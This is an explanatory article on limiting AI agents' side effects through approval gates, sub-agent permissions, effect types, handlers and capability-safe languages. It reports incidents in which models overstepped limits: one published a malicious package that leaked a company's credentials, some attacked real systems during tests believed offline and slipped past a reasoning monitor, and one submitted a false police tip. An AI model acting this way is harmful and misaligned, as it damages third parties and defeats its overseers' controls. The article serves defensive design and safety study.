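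The program that runs the file may have permissions the agent never had. In Codex's cloud version, the setup phase has network access and secrets, while the agent by default has neither. If a later setup used a file the agent had edited, the edits would take effect with more access than the agent had when it made them. A gate that checked only the agent's own permissions would not flag the edits.

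Even a file of plain data can have delayed effects. Suppose the shop's computer emails the price list to regular customers every night. If the agent writes 42.0 instead of 4.20 during an internal update at noon, the nightly job will run as the owner set it up and send customers the wrong price.

Once a file leaves the owner's machine, its author can't know who will run it. During a security test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was online for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model did not know this company existed,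 but the package's code ran on the scanner and sent out the company's credentials. The upload was obviously an external action, but its reach depended on how other people's software handled new packages. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install.

One fix is to require approval before the agent changes any file that other software executes. This works for the shop owner, who may have two or three such files, but it is impractical for a programmer whose agent writes code all day, nearly all of it meant to run. For programmers, it is better to apply the limit when the code runs. The harness can run anything the agent wrote inside a sandbox that has no more access than the agent had, and ask a person for approval only when the program needs more.

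### Work handed to another agent

Agents increasingly pass parts of a task to sub-agents, which are additional model sessions with their own instructions and tools. A person who approves the delegation tends to assume that the sub-agent will stay within its task description and that the main session's approval settings still apply. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report against each assumption.

In the first report, a Codex sub-agent was supposed to do a read-only review of proposed code changes. It called an image generator and saved an unrelated picture outside the repository (the project's store of code). The repository was unchanged, so anyone who compared its files before and after would have concluded that the review had been read-only.

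The user's report suggested prompt injection or a corrupted tool call as possible causes, but a contributor to the project classified the incident as model behavior. Users of the coding tool Cursor have seen something similar. A reply on its forum, in *Generating unnecessary images*, calls it "a known quirk" that GPT-5.2 sometimes uses the image tool when it shouldn't. An unwanted picture does little harm, but the incident shows that the user wanted a "read-only" sub-agent and its tools allowed more. The obvious fix is to give a reviewing sub-agent only tools that read.

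The other report concerns Goose, an open-source agent. The main session required approval for sensitive tools, but the sub-agent it started ran tool calls in automatic mode without sending the user any approval requests. A project maintainer acknowledged the bug.

37signals had made much the same mistake with its pop-up confirmations, which appeared on the route that a person with a browser normally took, while Google's program took a different one. In Goose, the approval setting belonged to the parent session, but the effect happened in the child session. One fix is to start each sub-agent with its parent's approval mode or a stricter one, but the next feature that creates sessions might repeat the bug. Attaching the approval check to the tool is more reliable, because every caller then has to pass it. Tan and colleagues require an approval request before every write anywhere in the workflow,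 including writes that the agent delegates.

Passing every approval request up to one user brings back the fatigue that sorting was meant to relieve. The user also gets questions from sub-agents they never spoke to, about steps in a plan they may not have read.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

All of these mechanisms can operate even when everyone knows where the boundary is. In the evaluations that produced the malicious package, however, the people running the test were also wrong about where it was.

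The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skill by asking the player to retrieve data hidden on another machine. Anthropic's prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that worked with it on these evaluations. Attacking a fictional company inside a sealed network is an internal action, but the same commands can be break-ins when the network is open.

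Anthropic found three such incidents in July 2026 when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, after OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. In one of them, the exercise's fictional target shared a name with a real company's web domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first review had missed.

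Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It had at first judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had been working from a false description. In September, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the environment was not a simulation. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Giving models a correct description may therefore not be enough to prevent such incidents.

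Opus 4.7 responded better to correction. It had identified its target as a real company and treated the company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead significantly less often. Stating the boundary accurately therefore helps some models, but it doesn't replace a network that enforces the boundary.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on, supports the same conclusion. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and those actions affected real people and organizations. Both sets of tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, so they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

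Automatic monitors can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. A gate needs to get information about where the boundary is from the network itself, because if it relies on the agent for this, it will be wrong whenever the agent is.

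A task described as an "example", like one described as "offline", can still affect the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases that Anthropic considers significantly less severe, including one in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model made up a sighting and submitted it.

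The model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. The police system received it as a real tip, flagged it as spam and did not pass it on to investigators. The model submitted the form on July 18, and Anthropic didn't discover this until September 28.

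The most direct fix is to try to reach the internet from inside the test machine before the test starts. Anthropic says measures such as carefully validating every internet path and live monitoring could have prevented the July incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet, but the later reruns of Mythos 5 make this less convincing.

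Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that the company has since added to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reported that in October Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

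### Which effects a truthful tool label would reveal

Accurate labels on individual tools would have prevented some of these surprises. If the web applications of 2005 had required POST requests for deletion, Google's program would have had no delete links to follow. If the image generator had been labeled as saving its output, a harness that gave the reviewer only read-only tools would have withheld it. An accurate description of aider's option would have warned the user that it made the change as well as showing it. The existing hints are enough for web searches, provided the gate checks the open-world hint instead of automatically approving everything marked read-only.

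Labels help less when one tool does many things. A browser tool's label has to cover every page the tool can open, so reading a news article and sending a tip to the police would get the same label. A tool that posts chat messages can carry the open-world hint, but its developer may not know whether a particular workspace has previews switched on. In both cases, the gate would have to check the specific call.

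A label on a memory or file action can be accurate and still not help. Saving a note changes nothing outside the memory store, but the disclosure in Bhattarai and Vu's scenario happens later, when the agent answers a different person. Similarly, a file-writing tool only writes files, but a scheduler that the tool's developer has never seen determines whether one of those files runs at midnight and with whose permissions.

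Goose's main session already held the tool for approval, so the tool didn't need a better label. The missing information was about the sub-agent's mode. The tool in the evaluations ran commands, and such a tool can reach whatever its machine can reach. Labeling it "cannot contact outside systems" would have been wrong, because the network the models were using was not sealed as Anthropic thought.

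## What can effect types and handlers show about an agent's actions?

An accurate label on a tool describes only that tool, but one step of an agent's work may combine several tools with ordinary code that decides which of them to run. Programming-language researchers use effect typing to work out the label of such a combination from the labels of its parts before anything runs. They also have a precise account of handlers, which are pieces of code that, like an agent's harness, receive a request and decide whether to carry it out.

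### A type that lists what code may request

In many programming languages, every function has a type, which specifies the kinds of value it takes and returns. A function that counts the words in a message has the type `Message → Number`. The compiler, which checks code and translates it for the machine, uses types to reject mistakes such as giving this function a number instead of a message.

An ordinary type leaves out whatever the function does along the way. Two functions can both have the type `Price → Text` although one only puts the price into a sentence and the other emails that sentence to a supplier and returns "sent". An effect type adds a list of the operations that the function may request:

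```
format : Price → Text ! { }
accept : Price → Text ! {write_price, send_email}
```

The exclamation mark comes from Bauer and Pretnar's *An Effect System for Algebraic Effects and Handlers* (2013). They write *A* ! Δ for code that returns a value of type *A* and might call any of the operations in the set Δ, which they call the code's "dirt". If the set is empty, the code is pure.

The compiler works out the set of operations from the code. When one step follows another, it combines their sets. When the code chooses between two branches, the compiler includes the operations of both, because either could run. A function's set also includes the operations of any function it calls.

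The resulting list is an upper limit on what `accept` can do. `accept` may not send an email on every run, but it can never search the web, because that operation is not listed. The list is therefore most useful for showing what `accept` cannot do. If the shop owner wanted the agent to record prices and never write to suppliers, they could require a type without `send_email`, and the compiler would reject `accept` before it ran.

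### From memory regions to requests

Early effect systems tracked the computer's own memory. In *Types and Effects*, an MIT thesis supervised by David Gifford, Lucassen (1987) proposed languages in which every expression has both a type and an effect. The effects were allocating, reading and writing in named regions of memory. Part of the aim was speed, since a compiler can safely arrange for two pieces of code to run at the same time if their effects don't interfere. Lucassen and Gifford (1988) followed the thesis with a conference paper, *Polymorphic Effect Systems*.

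Agents pose a problem that Lucassen also faced in finding programs' side effects. The standard methods traced which procedures call which, but they failed when a program could pass procedures around as values, because nobody could know in advance which one would run. Lucassen made the effect part of the procedure's type, so the information stays with the procedure wherever the program stores or passes it.

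Around 1990, Eugenio Moggi gave side effects a common mathematical form, which *Handling Algebraic Effects* (Plotkin and Pretnar, 2013) summarizes. A computation that returns a value from a set *A* is an element of another set, *TA*, where *T* depends on the kind of effect. For code that may fail with an exception, *TA* is *A* + **exc**, so the outcome is either a value from *A* or an exception. *T* is a monad, which means it has rules for treating a plain value as a computation and for running one computation after another.

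Moggi's account describes what a computation with effects is, but not what causes the effects. In *Notions of computation determine monads*, Plotkin and Power (2002) described an effect by the operations that cause it, such as reading or writing a memory cell, and by equations that those operations obey. For example, reading a cell just after writing to it returns the value written. They could generate several of the main monads from these operations and equations. In *Algebraic Operations and Generic Effects*, they also defined generic effects, which a programmer can use like ordinary function calls.

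On this view, a computation either returns a value or performs an operation whose outcome determines how the computation continues. The same description fits an agent, whose tool calls are the operations.

Exception handling didn't fit the scheme at first. Suppose a program chooses between two alternatives and then carries on. Moving the later code into both alternatives changes nothing. But if a program wraps some code in an exception handler and then carries on, moving the later code inside the wrapper does change the program, because the handler now catches failures in the later code too. In symbols, where *E* is the surrounding code,

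$$E[\text{choose}(M,N)] = \text{choose}(E[M],E[N])$$

but no such equation holds for a handler. Plotkin and Pretnar therefore gave handlers a separate role. Operations create effects, and handlers interpret them. They then extended handlers from exceptions to every effect that operations and equations can describe. Their examples include timeouts, rollback and redirecting a program's output.

An exception ends the code that raised it, so an exception handler can only supply a substitute. The more general effect handler also receives the continuation, which is the rest of the program, paused at the request. The handler can resume it with a real result or an invented one, or abandon it.

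In Eff, a language Bauer and Pretnar study, every operation is a paused request. Operations "do not actually perform effects", and handlers control what happens to them. Similarly, an agent's tool call is a request, and the harness controls what happens to it.

### One email under three handlers

Here is a small program that accepts the supplier's price:

```
accept(price):
    write_price(price)
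    status = send_email("supplier", "We accept " + price)
    return status
```

And here are three handlers for `send_email`, where `k` is the continuation:

```
ask first:  send_email(to, body), k  →
                if ask_owner(to, body) then k(send_email(to, body))
                else return "refused"

dry run:    send_email(to, body), k  →  k("sent")

log only:   send_email(to, body), k  →  write_log(to, body); k("sent")
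```

The first handler, sign-off, pauses the program at `send_email` and shows the owner the recipient and the text. If the owner says yes, the handler sends the message and resumes the program with the mail server's reply. If the owner says no, the handler drops the rest of the program and returns "refused". A less drastic version would resume the program with "refused" as the result, so that the agent could try something else.

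The program contains no approval code and runs unchanged under all three handlers, so a developer can test it with the dry run and then switch to approval. The dry run also implements the skip from the test for internal actions, because it withholds the effect and supplies the value. Returning a made-up "sent" lets the program continue as usual, but an agent that reads it may tell the owner that the supplier has received an answer.

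The compiler can work out the effects of a program inside a handler. In the notation of Tan and colleagues, the rule is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{after}} = (\varepsilon \setminus H) \cup \varepsilon_h$$

where ε is the set of operations the program may request, *H* is the set that the handler receives, and ε<sub>h</sub> is the set that the handler itself may request. In words, take the program's operations, remove the handled ones, and add the handler's own. For `accept`, ε contains `write_price` and `send_email`, and *H* contains only `send_email`.

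| Handler | What the handler may request | Effects that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | `ask_owner`, `send_email` | `write_price`, `ask_owner`, `send_email` |
| Dry run | Nothing | `write_price` |
| Log only | `write_log` | `write_price`, `write_log` |

In the first row, the handler removes `send_email` and then adds it back, because it requests the effect itself after approval. A handler doesn't catch its own requests, so they pass outward to the next handler and eventually to the part of the harness that delivers mail. The second row shows that the dry run is incomplete, because it intercepts the email but still lets the program change the price list.

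In ETAS, Tan and colleagues' language, a handler can resume the program at most once per request. Some other languages let a handler resume several times, which is useful for exploring alternatives. For an agent, resuming twice would repeat everything after the paused request, including sending any later emails.

Handlers can also be nested. Di Wang's *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (2025) does this for Python scripts that call language models. With different handlers, the same script can make live calls, replay recorded answers for a test, or make many calls in parallel. On one number puzzle, parallel handlers cut the running time from 413 seconds to 37.

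In Wang's design, a request goes to the innermost handler that accepts it, and any request that handler makes goes to the handlers further out. The order of handlers therefore matters when a developer combines an approval handler with a logger that passes requests on. A logger inside the approval handler records every email the program requests, including those the owner refuses, while a logger outside it records only the approved ones.

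Wang's system has no effect types and no rule about approval, so it doesn't warn a developer who forgets the approval handler. Established languages can also lack such a warning. OCaml now has handlers, but *A monadic interpreter and type-and-effect checker* (2026) notes that OCaml doesn't enforce effect safety before a program runs. Research languages such as Koka track effects in types.

### How a handled write drops out of the type

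The subtraction in the rule is deliberate. Bauer and Pretnar consider it an important feature that code which reads and updates a variable becomes pure once a handler handles those reads and updates.

Lucassen had a similar technique for memory. An expression can declare a private region, write in it, and still have the effect `PURE`. In the thesis's example, an expression creates a memory cell containing FALSE, overwrites it with TRUE, and returns the contents. No caller could distinguish this from an expression that just returns TRUE. The compiler hides the write only if the returned value can't refer to the private region, so nothing can access the region after the expression finishes. A function that sorts a list in place can then count as pure, even though it writes to memory.

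An agent's saved notes fail that condition, as they did the one for observational purity. Suppose the harness provides memory through a handler that receives `write_note` and `read_note` and keeps the notes in a file. The two steps of the one-bit note would then look like this:

| Step | What the step requests | Effects that remain after the memory handler |
|---|---|---|
| A: write down whether to accept the price | `write_note` | None |
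| B: read the note and reply | `read_note`, `send_email` | `send_email` |

A gate that looked only at the last column would pass step A as pure, although step A decides what the supplier hears.

The rule is sound, and it would add the handler's file write to the type if the compiler knew about it. In practice, the outermost handlers belong to the harness, which may be written in a language without effect types. Bauer and Pretnar's core language omits the built-in handlers that deal with the outside world. Even if every handler were typed, another handler further out could intercept the file write and remove it from the type again.

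Dry runs also lose information. Under the dry run, the type of `accept` doesn't include `send_email`, which is accurate about what reaches the supplier. But a reviewing step's type under a dry run doesn't show whether the step ever tries to send email. If it does, the request will go out as soon as the developer changes the handler.

### Two records in ETAS

Tan and colleagues published ETAS in July 2026 as a language for building agent systems. For each piece of code, its compiler records the set of escaping effects, which follows the rule above and shrinks when a handler takes over an operation. The compiler also keeps a summary of all the requests that the code may make, in order, including those that a handler answers locally. A handler can add its own requests to the summary or cut a run short, but it can't keep a request that the code makes out of the summary.

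Under the dry run, the only escaping effect of `accept` is `write_price`, but its summary is `write_price` followed by `send_email`. Step A of the one-bit note has no escaping effects, though its summary still includes `write_note`.

Developers can write contracts about the summary. In two of Tan and colleagues' examples, an agent reviews patches (proposed changes to a project's code) and may apply them. The `ReviewOnly` contract covers the reviewing part and excludes writes, so code under it may not even request that the system apply a patch. The contract would also have blocked the Codex sub-agent's stray picture, provided the image tool declared that it writes files.

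The `ApprovedApply` contract is a rule about order:

```
Approval.request >> Repo.apply
```

Every request to apply a patch must come after a request for approval. Writing *g* for a request for approval and *w* for a request to write the patch, the compiler translates the contract into

$$1 \sqcup g;(g \sqcup w)^{*}$$

Here 1 means no requests, ⊔ means "or", the semicolon means "followed by", and the star means "any number of times". A run satisfies the contract if it makes no requests, or if its first request is for approval. After that it may request approval and write in any order.

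The example workflow asks for approval (*g*) and then either applies the patch (*w*) or stops, so its summary is *g*;(1 ⊔ *w*). At any point in a run, the workflow has made no requests, only *g*, or *g* then *w*. The compiler accepts the workflow because all three cases fit the contract, so the order doesn't need to be checked again while the program runs.

If a developer puts the write request before the approval request, every run begins with a write, and the compiler rejects the program. If one branch requests approval first and another writes first, the compiler accepts the program but attaches a monitor. The monitor tracks requests as they happen and halts the run if a write comes before any request for approval.

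All of this still applies when the developer installs a dry-run handler. A simulated write still needs an earlier request for approval, and `ReviewOnly` still forbids it. ETAS also logs requests, handled operations, completed operations and refusals as separate events. Dry runs and live runs both log a request, but a dry run then logs a handled operation and a live run logs a completed one, so somebody reading the log can tell the two apart.

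### What the theorems and tests establish

Tan and colleagues prove a soundness theorem for both records. If a program passes the compiler, its requests in any finite run follow an order the summary allows. Every operation that the host (the system that performs the real effects) carries out also belongs to the set of escaping effects.

A second theorem guarantees that whenever a handler takes an operation, the log contains the request immediately before the entry for its handling, and neither entry can disappear later. Installing a handler also never lets an operation reach the host without the usual checks. So a handler can remove a memory write from the first record, as in any effect system, but a gate can still find it in the second record.

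Tan and colleagues tested the part of Nomo, a coding agent written in ETAS, that decides which files to read or search. They replaced the model and the tools with handlers that supplied prepared answers. Of the ten scenarios they ran, four finished normally and six stopped where they were supposed to. The handlers answered all 19 requests correctly (12 to the model, five to read files and two to search). In this setup the program needed only the console from the outside world, but the summary still listed all three kinds of handled request.

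They also gave the compiler six small programs. It accepted the two valid ones, which asked for approval before applying a patch, one live and one as a dry run. It rejected the four altered ones. The first never asked for approval, and the second asked only after applying the patch. In the third, a handler intercepted a write that the contract forbade, which ordinary effect typing would miss. The fourth let a write escape without declaring it.

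Six programs are few, but Tan and colleagues also ran a much larger check on a separate model of the contracts, written in Python. They tried 384 contracts on every possible sequence of up to six requests, and all 419,712 of the model's verdicts matched a direct reading of the rules.

The results are good evidence that ETAS enforces the contracts it receives, but they don't measure how many harmful actions it would stop in a working agent. No live model took part in the safety tests, the tested part of Nomo only reads and searches, and the people who built the compiler also chose the faults it was tested on. A developer could also write the wrong contract, and the compiler would still enforce it.

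### Requested, granted, and granted for this patch

`ApprovedApply` proves less than its name suggests, because it checks only the order of requests. Here is what it makes of five possible runs:

| What happens | Does it satisfy `ApprovedApply`? |
|---|---|
| The agent asks, the owner agrees, the agent applies the patch | Yes |
| The agent applies the patch, then asks | No |
| The agent asks, the owner refuses, the agent applies the patch anyway | Yes |
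| The owner agrees to one patch, the agent applies a different one | Yes |
| The owner agrees once, the agent applies three patches | Yes |

Tan and colleagues supplement the contract with two checks. An ordinary `if` in the workflow checks whether the answer was yes. Before each real write, the host also runs a check they call a grant, which uses the actual arguments and the run's history to determine whether the agent may write to that location and whether anyone consented to this particular patch.

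The compiler can prove in advance that a workflow's steps follow the permitted order. It can't detect a missing `if`, because a workflow that asks for approval and then writes regardless of the answer still follows that order. The theorems guarantee that the grant check runs before every real write, but whoever configures the host decides what it checks.

Most of the shop owner's protection therefore comes from the grant. The owner cares whether they approved 4.20 euros for this supplier, and the order of two requests shows only a small part of that. On its own, the contract is more like the standing permission that sign-off was meant to replace, because it allows any number of messages after one question at the start. Tying an approval to the exact content the person saw has to be done separately.

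### An agent that may choose any tool

The patch workflow is a fixed script in which the developer decided on the order of the steps. Many agents instead run a loop and leave the order to the model:

```
repeat
    call = model(history)
    history = history + run(call)
until the model has finished
```

The compiler can't predict which tool the model will choose, so it has to allow for all of them. The loop's effects are the effects of all its tools combined, and its summary allows every tool, any number of times, in any order. For the shop owner's agent, the type might list `read_inbox`, `write_file`, `search_web` and `send_email`. That is correct, but the owner could have learned as much from the list of tools. An order contract on such a loop needs a monitor, so requests are again decided one at a time while the agent runs.

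Broad tools are as much of a problem for effect types as for labels, because an effect such as `run_command` covers both printing the date and erasing a disk.

Types become useful again when the developer divides the loop into parts with fewer tools. One part could read the supplier's message and return a price, with `read_inbox` as its only operation. That part can't send mail, even if the message leads the model to try. Types can also track delegation if a sub-agent is an ordinary component of the program, because the compiler adds the sub-agent's requests to those of the part that called it. The Goose sub-agent that bypassed its parent's approval setting would then have appeared in the parent's summary.

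Effect types also suit agents that write code, because the compiler can check the code before it runs. Tan and colleagues let two agents revise their own harnesses over five rounds. The agents could change prompts, tool selection and how results were processed, but not the contracts, and every revision had to pass the compiler. The accuracy of the agent that answered finance questions rose from 69.9% to 78.9%. A person could approve the fixed contract once and let the compiler check the revisions, as long as the contract covers the effects they care about.

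### Checking the harness instead of the agent's program

Another way to deal with an unpredictable agent is to prove properties of the harness. McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, defines a wrapper that fits around any handler. Before each operation, the wrapper checks trust and permission, among other things. If every check succeeds, it lets the handler proceed and then records what happened; otherwise, the handler never receives the operation.

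The wrapper checks memory reads and writes, language model queries and tool calls in the same way, so step A of the one-bit note would go through a check just as the email does. In McCann, pure computation is the only kind of internal action that skips the check.

McCann proved the main results in Rocq, software that verifies each step of a proof. The safety theorem holds for every program and every handler. Inside the wrapper, a check precedes every outside effect, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do. *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (2026), McCann's more general companion paper, contrasts this approach, which constrains the handlers, with research that verifies programs against arbitrary handlers.

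The transparency theorem shows that if every check in a run succeeds, the program computes the same result as it would without the wrapper, apart from the wrapper's own records. A gate therefore doesn't interfere with permitted work, at least in the model, which leaves out delays and timing.

A refusal is harsher here than in the ask-first handler because McCann's program runs forever without producing anything when a check fails. It can't return a wrong answer, but the shop owner's agent would hang instead of reporting that it couldn't send the reply. A working harness would have to return an error, and the transparency theorem doesn't cover what an agent does after a refusal.

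The checks also examine each operation by itself, using its kind, trust level and required permissions. McCann shows the limits of this with two programs that begin with the same kind of memory operation. One stops and the other runs forever, and no such check can distinguish them. A similar problem arises when one note records a price and another contains an instruction to always accept this supplier's prices, because both are memory writes that need the same permission. The wrapper guarantees a point where each note can be checked, but the check would have to examine the note's content to be of much use.

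### What the proofs take on trust

All these proofs describe a model of the system. McCann assumes that the running software implements the wrapper faithfully, and supports this with tests that found no disagreement on more than 70,000 randomly generated sequences of operations. Tan and colleagues assume that every effect passes through the checked harness and that the host's operations have no effects beyond those they report.

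The second assumption is hard to meet with tools from other companies. The compiler can't read the code on a remote server, so it has to accept the effects that the developer declares. The developer could take these from the Model Context Protocol's hints, but some irreversible tools have a read-only hint. The compiler would then accept a "read-only" workflow that could do permanent damage, even though it had checked the types correctly.

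Even honest declarations omit effects that other software adds later, such as a link preview or the nightly price email. The agent never requests these effects, so neither of ETAS's records contains them.

The first assumption also fails if the agent's code can reach the disk or the network without going through a declared operation, as when a library opens its own connection. Effect types don't prevent this. The language or the machine has to block such access, for example by requiring code to hold a capability for each effect it causes.

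## Can a capability-safe language guarantee that a step has no side effects?

A library can usually open its own network connection because most systems check which user is running a program and ignore which part of the program makes the request. All code in the program therefore has the user's permissions, which programmers call ambient authority. In a capability-safe language, code can cause an effect only if it holds a capability for that effect, a value the code can't forge. A step that holds no capabilities should have no side effects, provided the language offers no other way to cause them.

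### Two ways to copy a file

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain ambient authority with two Unix commands that do the same job:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command gives `cp` two file names, and `cp` opens the files itself. `cp` needs access to every file the user can open, since the user might name any of them. In the second command, the shell (the program that reads what the user types) opens the two files and passes `cat` a handle to each. Unix still runs `cat` with all the user's access, but `cat` could do this job with only the two handles.

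An agent's email tool works like `cp`. The agent gives it a recipient's name, and the tool has the owner's full access to the mailbox. If text in a supplier's message leads the agent to give a different name, the tool uses the same access to email that recipient.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, lost its billing information because of a similar design. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The operating system let the compiler write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

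Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its user and its own license, and no way to keep them separate. Having the compiler check file names would not have helped much, because some users might have had good reasons to write to that directory, and somebody would have had to maintain a list of its sensitive files. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and at one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

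With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access control.

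### Object capabilities in E and Joe-E

In an object-capability language, capabilities are ordinary references to objects. Code has only the references it started with, those to objects it creates, and those that other code passes to it. It can't turn a name or a number into a reference. Miller's dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006) presents one such language, E.

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In the one-bit note example, step A has permission only to write a file. But step B reads that file before writing to the supplier, so step A also has authority over what the supplier receives. A list of step A's capabilities would include the note but not the mailbox.

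*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) turns Java into an object-capability language by forbidding parts of it. Ordinary Java code can turn any file name into an object that reads or deletes that file, so Joe-E removes that operation. It also removes a method that returns the folder containing a file, because code could call it repeatedly to get from one harmless file to the whole disk. Global variables may hold only data that never changes, since two parts of a program could otherwise communicate through them. Exceptions can't carry capabilities, because code that catches an exception might then receive a capability it was never supposed to have.

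These rules let Joe-E guarantee strict limits on what some code can do. In one example, an image viewer accepts plug-ins from strangers. Each plug-in receives bytes and returns a picture, and a checker confirms before the program runs that the plug-in object can never change. A malicious plug-in could return the wrong picture, but it couldn't contact anyone or remember one image while decoding the next.

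The guarantee depends on people having reviewed Java's libraries method by method, which Mettler and colleagues call a substantial weakness of their approach. A security review of the equivalent list for E had found several methods that should not have been on it, and Mettler and colleagues thought their own list might contain the same kind of mistake.

### What code may request and what it holds

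An effect type lists the operations that code may request, while a capability is something the code holds. Capabilities can be more specific. For example, the operation `send_email` covers every address, but a capability could be an object that can only reply to one supplier. However, programs pass capabilities around as they run, so it can be hard to tell from a function's code which ones it will have.

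Capture checking combines the two ideas by recording in a function's type which capabilities it can reach. In Scala, a language related to Java, the types of three steps might look like this:

```
format : Price -> Text
accept : Price ->{prices, mail} Text
step A : Price ->{note} Unit
```

The braces contain the capture set, an upper limit on the capabilities that the function can use. `format` can use none, so it is pure. `Unit` means that step A returns nothing of interest. A function written with `=>` may hold any capabilities.

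Step A writes the one-bit note. A memory handler removed the write from the step's effect type, but the step's capture set still contains `note` because the function needs the note to run.

### How TACIT runs an agent's code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that applies capture checking to agents. The agent writes a short Scala program and submits it as a single tool call, instead of calling its tools one by one, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use TACIT through the Model Context Protocol. A server compiles the program and runs it only if it passes the compiler's checks. Otherwise the agent receives the error message and can try again.

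A program that passes the compiler's checks can access files, run commands and use the network only through TACIT's library. An agent that kept its normal shell could bypass the compiler, so the project's documentation, lampepfl's *TACIT*, recommends switching off the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools.

Secret files need further protection, because an agent often has good reasons both to read a secret and to send messages. TACIT returns the contents of such a file in a wrapper called `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` method applies a function to the contents and wraps the result, but it accepts only pure functions. Suppose the shop owner keeps purchase costs in a secret file:

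```scala
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val costs = readClassified("secrets/costs.txt")

  // accepted
  val tidy = costs.map(text => text.trim)

  // rejected
  val copied = costs.map { text =>
    access("notes.txt").write(text)
    text
  }
}
```

The first function removes spaces from both ends of the text and holds no capabilities. The second also copies the text into an ordinary file, which requires the file-system capability. Its type is therefore `String ->{fs} String`, where `fs` stands for that capability, but `map` requires `String -> String`. The compiler rejects the program before it can read the file, whether the agent wrote the copying line by mistake or because of a prompt injection.

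### The three requirements

Odersky and colleagues require three properties of any language used in this way:

| Requirement | Definition | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability safety | Code can't forge a capability or hide that it needs one | The agent could make its own permission to open the wrapper |
| Capability completeness | Capabilities control every effect that matters for safety, except those that the system contains at runtime | The agent could print a secret using an ordinary library function |
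| Local purity | A type can limit a particular computation to certain capabilities, or to none | `map` would have no way to refuse the copying function |

Local purity applies to parts of a program, so the agent can still write files and send requests elsewhere. Capability completeness resembles the ETAS assumption that every effect passes through the checked harness, but here the language has to enforce it.

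Ordinary Scala has neither of the first two properties, so TACIT uses a restricted version called safe mode. Safe mode forbids unchecked type conversions and runtime reflection (code that inspects and manipulates the program itself), because either could prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. It also tracks changes to variables and allows global objects only if their own code is safe. Exceptions remain possible, because any program can run out of memory or divide by zero. TACIT catches them while the program runs and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any other result.

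Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable", and according to VirtusLab's *Safe Scala an introduction*, safe mode was at first available only in nightly builds of the compiler. In March 2026, TACIT was still enforcing the restrictions by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns. Glama's *TACIT*, a later copy of the documentation, lists the compiler's own safe mode as on by default, in addition to the pattern search. The underlying type system has computer-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues leave a proof for safe mode itself to future work.

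### Capabilities that expire

A capability that the agent could keep would be like a standing permission. TACIT ties each one to a block of code, such as the braces after `requestFileSystem("/shop")` above, and the capability stops working when the block ends. An agent might try to take it outside by returning a function that uses it:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  () => access("prices.txt").read()
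}
later()
```

The compiler rejects this too. The returned function holds the file-system capability, but the type of the block's result can't include a capability that exists only inside the block. Blocks for network access and for running commands work the same way. Opening any of them requires another capability, so the agent can't open one inside a function it passes to `map`.

These blocks limit how long an agent has access, but the agent's own code chooses the folder or the list of hosts. The later documentation describes outer limits that the operator can set. File access stays within the server's working directory unless the operator chooses otherwise. The operator's list of permitted hosts is optional, and without it only the list in the agent's program applies. An owner who wants to limit the agent to one supplier's website has to configure that separately.

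### What the agent sees and what the user sees
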